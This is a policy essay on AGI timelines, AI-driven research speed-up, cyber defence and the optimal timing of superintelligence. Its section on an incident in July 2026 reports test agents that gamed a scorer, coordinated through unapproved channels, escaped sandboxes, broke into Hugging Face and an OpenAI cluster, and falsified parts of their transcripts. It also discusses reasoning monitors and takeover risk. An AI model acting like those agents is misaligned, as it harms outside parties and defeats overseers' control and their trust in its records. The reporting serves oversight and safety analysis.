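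These numbers were already very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) noted in March that it had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none longer than 30 hours. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

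*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November, after METR added much longer tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, by the middle of 2028. At the pace from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, the same growth would take about three years.

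Even specialists have underestimated this trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about half that, and Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest 80 per cent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by December, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

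METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, so a one-week horizon does not mean that AI can do any job for a week. The people timed on these tasks start with little background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires rather than to staff who know the project. METR also found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

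The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the earlier rise in horizons may therefore have required little improvement in AI ability. Above 30 minutes, however, Fithian found the relationship close to the one METR assumes, so the unevenness doesn't explain the recent rise from a few hours to a week.

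Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. The AI Futures Project used to forecast automated programming from time horizons, but in August it gave more weight to other methods, partly because it was unsure that any finite horizon would be enough.

Models did worse in two tests of less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models named in the title ranked highest on Epoch's index of test scores.

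### How much AI research AI does

A model could fail at much of this office work and still bring AGI closer by helping to build its successor. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so errors in those ratings would affect it.

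The share of research that AI does also differs from how much AI speeds research up. If AI instantly did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of research and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true gain may be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead and lets them try more ideas. It may be smaller if people spend much of the time they save checking AI's work.

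Programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are hard to trust. The AI Futures Project cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic employees reported an average coding speed-up of 4 times, and a METR study that measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it.

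Many researchers have thought that AI would be slowest to acquire research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

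Eight problems are a small sample, and the test doesn't cover deciding which problem deserves attention. METR's staff left more of that decision to the models when they asked for new tests of AI, which may be why the results were so much worse. AI could therefore be very good at finding answers for a laboratory, and speed up its research a good deal, while people still choose most of the questions.

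The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that METR also tried to measure the effect on AI progress directly, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. An index combining many test scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026.

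Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also stresses that METR had no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration.

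METR's estimate nevertheless changed forecasts within days. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent at the time. After METR's estimate, he and his colleagues moved the likely date to 2027.

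Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, including late 2027 from the trend in Anthropic's automation figures. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate of AI's contribution. Several of these methods rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A result that a forecaster thought very unlikely should also raise some doubt about the measurement, particularly when other reasonable assumptions put the speed-up as low as 1.1.

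The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had slipped to late 2029, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this much are still useful, but lawmakers can't amend legislation after each revision.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has become more alarmed over the same months. In September he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. On a podcast that month, he said a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause,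 according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These warnings don't translate into a date for AGI, because AI might seize control before it can do every office job or long afterwards. But they show that an experienced alignment researcher thinks the dangerous period may have nearly begun.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this way of forecasting puts too much weight on what models can do in a laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process in which people adopt those products and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially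 in fields such as medicine where mistakes can be fatal.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do great damage only if people give it the means. They think organisations will usually have good reasons to keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on the system's access, since a company whose AI keeps making dangerous mistakes will lose money, customers or its licence.

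Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that resilience works better than restraint, so governments should strengthen the institutions and defences that limit harm from any source and help people recover from it. They argue that restricting who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. If AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence could make society less safe. They do favour policies that reduce uncertainty, such as better reporting of what AI is used for and what goes wrong.

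Current adoption fits their account fairly well, since it is modest for a technology that can finish a week's programming. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit from AI was unchanged at 37 per cent.

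Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the change to more creative tests. But the argument he and Narayanan make is strongest for the wider economy and much weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without persuading customers or waiting for regulators to approve it. Computing power and human judgement can still hold the research back, but the company does not have to spend decades rebuilding factories.

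Alexander estimates that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs about ten years after AGI arrives. He expects AI that is obviously smarter than the best humans in most fields only about four years after AGI. On those figures, superhuman AI would exist about six years before AI did half of knowledge-work jobs, so a government could learn little from low adoption about how close the danger was.

Narayanan and Kapoor later joined the *AI 2027* team to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both groups agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed a strong form of AGI soon, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such a system will arrive soon. If it is years away, resilience has time to work, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right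 that harsh restrictions would do a lot of harm for little gain. If it is close, their own argument gives less reason to rely on resilience alone, since institutions adapt slowly for the same reasons that businesses do.

### Planning with a spread of dates

Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034, eight years away, and he gives a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2027. As the example of the three arrival dates showed, anything that takes years to build has to be ready for the early dates.

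Policymakers don't have to decide which forecaster is right. Suppose a minister thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the AI Futures Project's view is sound, and takes the middle of its range, a 50 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028. The minister must then put the overall chance at 10 per cent or more, even if every other forecaster puts it at zero.

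Whether a 10 per cent chance of early arrival is enough to act on depends on how harmful it would be to be unprepared, compared with preparing for an early arrival that doesn't happen. If *p* is the probability of an early arrival, preparing is worthwhile when being unprepared would do more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily. That threshold is nine times as much harm at 10 per cent and three times at 25 per cent.

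For most kinds of preparation, acting too late easily does that much more harm than acting too early. A government that trains inspectors and drafts emergency powers too early has wasted some money and may have to repeal a law, while one that does so too late may lose control it can't regain. The case for an immediate halt is less clear, because halting too early would delay medicines and other benefits, and might also concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Short timelines therefore support building the ability to slow AI more clearly than they support slowing it now.

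Amodei reached a similar view from experience. In 2023 and 2024, he thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. By June 2026, he wanted binding tests for dangers that had already appeared and foundations for a faster response to later ones. A month later, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option ready because it was hard to predict how much such research would speed up progress.

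The option to slow AI is only useful if somebody knows when to use it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that the answers will come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Some of the evidence that would help is in material that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public. A government that intends to slow AI when the danger is close enough needs a legal right to see that material.

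## Whether protective tools can keep up: the record of AI incidents and defences

If protective tools will be ready before AGI, governments have little reason to slow AGI down, even if it arrives early. Software security is the best place to check whether the tools will be ready in time. In 2026 AI became very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic gave defenders its strongest model months before attackers could download anything similar. The defenders found thousands of serious flaws but repaired them much more slowly than they found them. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. This incident is some of the best evidence so far on whether rushing to build AGI is dangerous.

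### Tools worth speeding up

Buterin wanted to strengthen the world against attack with vaccines, air filters and secure software. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, would also use AI itself for protection. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three groups of applications. The first, which includes forecasting systems and automatic fact-checkers, would help people foresee dangers. The second would help rivals cooperate, for instance by checking, without exposing either side's secrets, that both are keeping to a treaty. The third would address particular dangers by automating alignment research, securing the computers that hold powerful models, or watching for new pathogens.

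Companies are already building the most profitable applications, so Forethought expects extra effort to bring those forward by only weeks or months. It thinks people could bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years if they collected training data, designed tests that show whether a tool is improving, or persuaded AI companies to reserve computing power for the work. Forethought argues that even a small gain could matter while AI is changing quickly, because a protective ability might then arrive before the danger it is meant to counter. It wants perhaps 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk to focus on such tools.

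The same reasoning supports a small delay. If two months decide which technology comes first, delaying the dangerous one by two months does as much good as speeding up the protective one by two months. Forethought still prefers speeding up protective tools. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue, much as Sandberg does, that a useful tool needs only one willing builder and meets less resistance than a limit on development.

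Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that some of these tools could also bring dangerous AI closer. They expect a negotiation tool to have very little effect on timelines, because it has little to do with how companies build AI. Automated alignment research is more troubling, because the same methods may also help automate research that makes AI more capable. They would weigh any shortening of timelines against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

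Suppose automated alignment research would arrive two months after the dangerous AI it is meant to make safe. Bringing it forward by three months would make it arrive a month before that AI if nothing else changed. But if each month gained also brought the dangerous AI forward by half a month, the research would still arrive two weeks late, and it would have to be brought forward by more than four months to arrive first. If each month gained brought the dangerous AI forward by a full month, no gain would be enough. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't estimate how large this effect is. It is probably largest for alignment research, the tool that matters most if the main danger is AI that nobody can control.

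Forethought warns that tools for cooperation could help a small clique hold on to power, or let people extort others by committing themselves to a threat. But these tools could also make it easier to slow AI down. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty if they can check that others are complying, and better security would keep a paused developer's models from leaking to rivals. Someone who thinks slowing AI is infeasible today could therefore build these tools and make it more feasible later.

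### What early access gave defenders

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is a repair. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 more organisations to this programme, called Project Glasswing, in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

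Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has kept them up to date since.

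| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports already waiting. In the spring, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. By November, Claude had also flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked only about one in six.

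These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they may reasonably ignore one in code that attackers can't easily reach. Anthropic sent most of the reports without an independent check, so some of them describe no real flaw. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was something fishy about the data and objected to Anthropic's request that people simply trust it. Anthropic has since been publishing details of flaws as their confidentiality periods end, but most of the 5,087 are still secret.

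Companies repairing their own code did far better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to write to a volunteer and wait. Much of the delay therefore comes from a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept a repair. This supports the case for only speeding up protection, because paying more maintainers would cost very little compared with slowing an industry.

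### What a six-month head start allows

Early access to a model helps defenders only until attackers have one as good. Open-weight models matter most here because users can remove their safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for Epoch AI in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

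Suppose defenders have a six-month head start with a model that can find a flaw in hours. If it then takes four months to confirm the flaw, write the patch and get every user to install it, only flaws found in the first two months will be fixed everywhere before the head start ends. If the process takes seven months, none will be, however many the model finds. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but many organisations take much longer to install the patch.

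The number of people writing patches also matters. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers could fix 600 flaws during a six-month head start. Doubling either the head start or the monthly rate would allow 1,200, and doubling both would allow 2,400. Extra time is worth more when defenders work faster, which is a reason to combine slowing AI development with strengthening protection.

The head start has already run out for some abilities. Project Glasswing began on 7 April, and seven months later, on 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks that were better defended than AISI's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Two days before the weights came out, about seven in eight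 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. But attacking a simulated network is a different task from finding flaws in open-source code, so AISI's result doesn't mean that Kimi could find all of those flaws.

Patches can help attackers too. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker produced an exploit for a critical flaw and aimed it at government customers within nine hours of the flaw's disclosure, which is less time than many organisations need to convene a meeting to approve a patch.

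Hurrying is also risky, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help detect new kinds of attack. The update was faulty, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Defenders probably can't patch ten times faster without testing less and causing more such failures.

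Many specialists still expect defenders to win in the end. The experts Axios consulted think AI will eventually write software without security flaws, but that attackers will benefit two or three years before defenders do. A wave of critical disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took that strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. He expects the exponential rise in known vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time.

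If the experts who spoke to Axios are right, the greatest danger in cybersecurity will last a few years, while AI finds old flaws faster than people can fix them. A permanent limit would then be unnecessary, but even a one-year delay would cover a third to a half of that period, provided that it held back attackers and left defenders with the models they already had.

### Weakening one ability in a model

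Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Nobody outside the company could check its results until the weights came out.

Moonshot voluntarily held back one dangerous ability while the rest of its model improved, despite being in a very competitive industry. This is evidence that some restraint is possible under competition, although the commercial sacrifice may have been small, since the model still came close to the best closed ones.

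The effect on safety was probably small too. AISI ran its test after the removal and found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, so the public still got a strong hacking model about when earlier trends predicted. A model that programs well and can find its way around an unfamiliar computer system already has much of what an attacker needs, and defenders want the same skills. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Companies may be able to remove more next time, but an ability that depends on general competence will be harder to remove than one that depends on a few rare facts.

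### Biosecurity

Software makers can send a patch to a billion devices over the internet. Defences against disease are likely to take longer, even if AI speeds up the research, because people have to manufacture, test and install them.

In January 2025, Buterin reported in *d/acc* that open-source vaccines were making progress and that more people recognised the value of clean indoor air. But he set his story about the whole system working in 2042. In it, cities have already stopped two possible pandemics by monitoring wastewater. When a third virus appears, people's pocket devices can detect it in the air, and hospitals can make a vaccine within weeks. The outbreak ends after about 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

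Suppose each patient would normally infect six others, and that the cautious 60 per cent neither catch nor spread the virus. Each patient would then infect 2.4 people, and the outbreak would keep growing. Air filters would have to prevent nearly 60 per cent of the remaining infections to stop it. Nobody could fit enough of them in the few weeks after a new virus appeared, so they would have to be installed beforehand. If AGI arrives in three years, a defence that needs filters in most large buildings will probably not be ready.

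Forethought's 2025 list of tools to build includes screening systems that would stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous virus, and AI that would spot an outbreak early enough to contain it. Screening could start sooner than new ventilation in every school and office, because it needs the cooperation of the companies that make genetic material, which is much easier to arrange. But screening does little against a disease that is already spreading.

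Some AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests about biology, but this protection is weak when anyone can download the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks that could be used for either medicine or weapons. This does not show that it could guide a novice to a working weapon, which would also take materials and laboratory skill. But users can remove the safeguards even from open-weight models that do refuse, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Governments therefore can't rely on refusals and also need the slower physical defences.

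### The attack on Hugging Face

Cyberattacks and engineered diseases involve people who misuse AI, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It gave each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, a separate virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

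About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not approved, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Most tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. One agent became a coordinator and assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. About 700 eventually helped break into Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer.

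Many of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they were generally inclined to help the other agents and thought this would be useful to them. A few refused. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters before the company's security staff intervened on 19 July. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

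According to Amodei, milder incidents have happened in tests across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every leading developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

These cases make it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. Hundreds of agents pursued a harmful project for days without their developer noticing, even though some of the agents recognised it was wrong. But they were trying to score well on a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to take over anything larger. The incident is much stronger evidence that current training produces reckless behaviour than that it produces a lasting tendency to seek power. Recklessness alone might still lead a sufficiently capable system to do enormous damage.

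### Whether outside defences would have helped

Better security outside OpenAI would have helped somewhat. The agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet, and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in a software service that OpenAI ran. If defenders had already found and patched those flaws, the agents would have had more trouble getting out of their virtual computers and into other people's systems.

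But the model that led the attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start over people who must wait for an open-weight model. It can't give them a head start if a developer's unreleased system escapes, and such a system may be stronger than anything defenders can use.

The most useful protection was software OpenAI already had, which reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm. OpenAI used it on much of its other work but not on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings during the same kind of test.

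OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the service they were using, and the security team rebuilt it and allowed testing to resume. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand that agents had been communicating.

So protection can fail even when someone has invented the right tool and paid for it. Funding more alignment research would not have switched on OpenAI's alarms. A rule requiring developers to monitor their internal tests might have, if somebody had checked that they complied. Once OpenAI took the problem seriously, it had to pause some of its training to improve security, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A policy of only speeding up protective tools would have to allow for such pauses, because a developer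 can't always install a defence without slowing down.

### Learning from small failures

People who oppose slowing can reasonably reply that an earlier pause would have postponed the lessons of the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps left the same fault to appear first in a stronger model. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and even Amodei, who cites it as a reason to slow down, agrees that the economic damage was minimal. Because of what it learned, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a sufficiently capable model can use tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Staff are expected to halt work after a serious alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false.

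This way of learning works well while failures stay small, but Amodei doubts they will. He thinks a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than these, could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a rival company and gives no calculation for this prediction. But the July agents failed partly because they misunderstood the scorer, got in one another's way and ran out of time, and more capable agents would probably do better on all three.

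People also need accurate records to learn from AI incidents. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents in their data showed interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents successfully falsified small passages. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not the people who later read the transcripts, and they mostly left their written reasoning unaltered. Investigators relied heavily on that reasoning to work out what had happened. If a future model also hid its reasoning, people might learn little from an accident it caused.

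Outsiders learned less than OpenAI did. The three investigators spent a total of six days at the company and did not examine the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from their report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says a proper inquiry needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and search the training data. Without such access, other developers may not learn what caused the accident until they have a similar one.

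In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know whether it will be, but there may be little time to act on it. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities soon. If Epoch's six-to-seven-month gap holds, then by about February 2027 people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the best public models of July 2026. OpenAI's new monitoring will not cover the copies they run.

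## Models of the best time to build superintelligence

Even if protective tools arrive late, delaying superintelligence might do more harm than good. The largest harm is that people would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Philosophers and economists have built simple models to weigh those deaths against the chance that AI kills everyone. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting decades, depending mostly on whose lives they count and how quickly they expect safety research to reduce the risk.

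### Launching now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. It compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation still has a fatal disease, and likewise about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which would give people another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability *p*, a person can expect 1,400 × (1 − *p*) more years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97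 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on how much life people would gain. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Bostrom does not conclude that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, because launching now can be better than never launching and still be much worse than launching in five years. He counts only people who are already alive, leaving out the future generations central to much of his earlier work. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told critics that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more complex moral view.

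### How long to wait

Like Carlsmith, Bostrom weighs the deaths during a delay against the risk that safety research removes. Suppose people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and safety research cuts the remaining risk *p* at a rate *k*. If *k* is 0.1, the risk falls by just under 10 per cent a year.

Waiting a little longer has a cost, because some people die before the launch and lose their chance, 1 − *p*, of a life lasting 1/*m*₁ years. It also has two benefits. The risk falls by *kp* a year, and people enjoy some more ordinary life before taking the gamble. The best moment to launch is when the cost equals the benefits:

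*m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ = *kp*/*m*₁ + 1

Solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

If the risk starts at a higher level, *p*₀, it takes ln(*p*₀/*p*)/*k* years to fall to *p*. The paper's Appendix A gives the same result.

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. If *k* is 0.01, the stopping level is 69 per cent, so people should launch at once. If *k* is 0.1, the stopping level is 19 per cent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. If *k* is 0.5, the stopping level is below 5 per cent, but the risk falls to that level in about 4.8 years.

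His own table gives the percentage by which the risk falls each year, so its figures differ slightly. A 50 per cent fall each year corresponds to a *k* of about 0.69 and a wait of 3.9 years. The extract below includes a reader's correction of a misprint in the 1 per cent row.

| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
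| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety research favour an early launch. If research hardly reduces the risk, many people will die waiting for a small improvement. If it works very quickly, the risk is soon so low that further waiting gains little. The formula gives the longest waits at intermediate research speeds, but never more than ten years if the initial risk is 50 per cent.

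Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate gives an average of 40 more years of life, but the actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, the figure Carlsmith used. Most deaths come in old age, and the constant rate moves many of them into the next few years. The stopping rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision, so the lower figure suits short delays better. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and *k* at 0.1, using it lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 21. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would be older by then and dying at a higher rate.

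The correction matters even more at the 10 per cent risk that Buterin and Wiblin considered realistic. If *k* is 0.1, the optimal wait is zero with the model's death rate but four to five years with the actual death rate. So a moderate risk could justify a delay of a few years even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

### Discounting and the quality of life

Many people care less about benefits that arrive in the distant future. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3 per cent annually. This usually lengthens the wait, because discounting removes most of the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but little of the value of the years people might lose soon. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to launch. Finally, he supposes that each extra year is worth less to someone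 who already expects many, which makes people more cautious.

| What people value, with an initial risk of 50% | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
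| Both, and extra years worth progressively less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety research halves the risk each year, people with quite different values should all wait between three and four years. If it reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait ranges from none to 29 years, depending on their values. So people who disagree about how much distant benefits matter could still agree on a delay if they knew safety research was working well.

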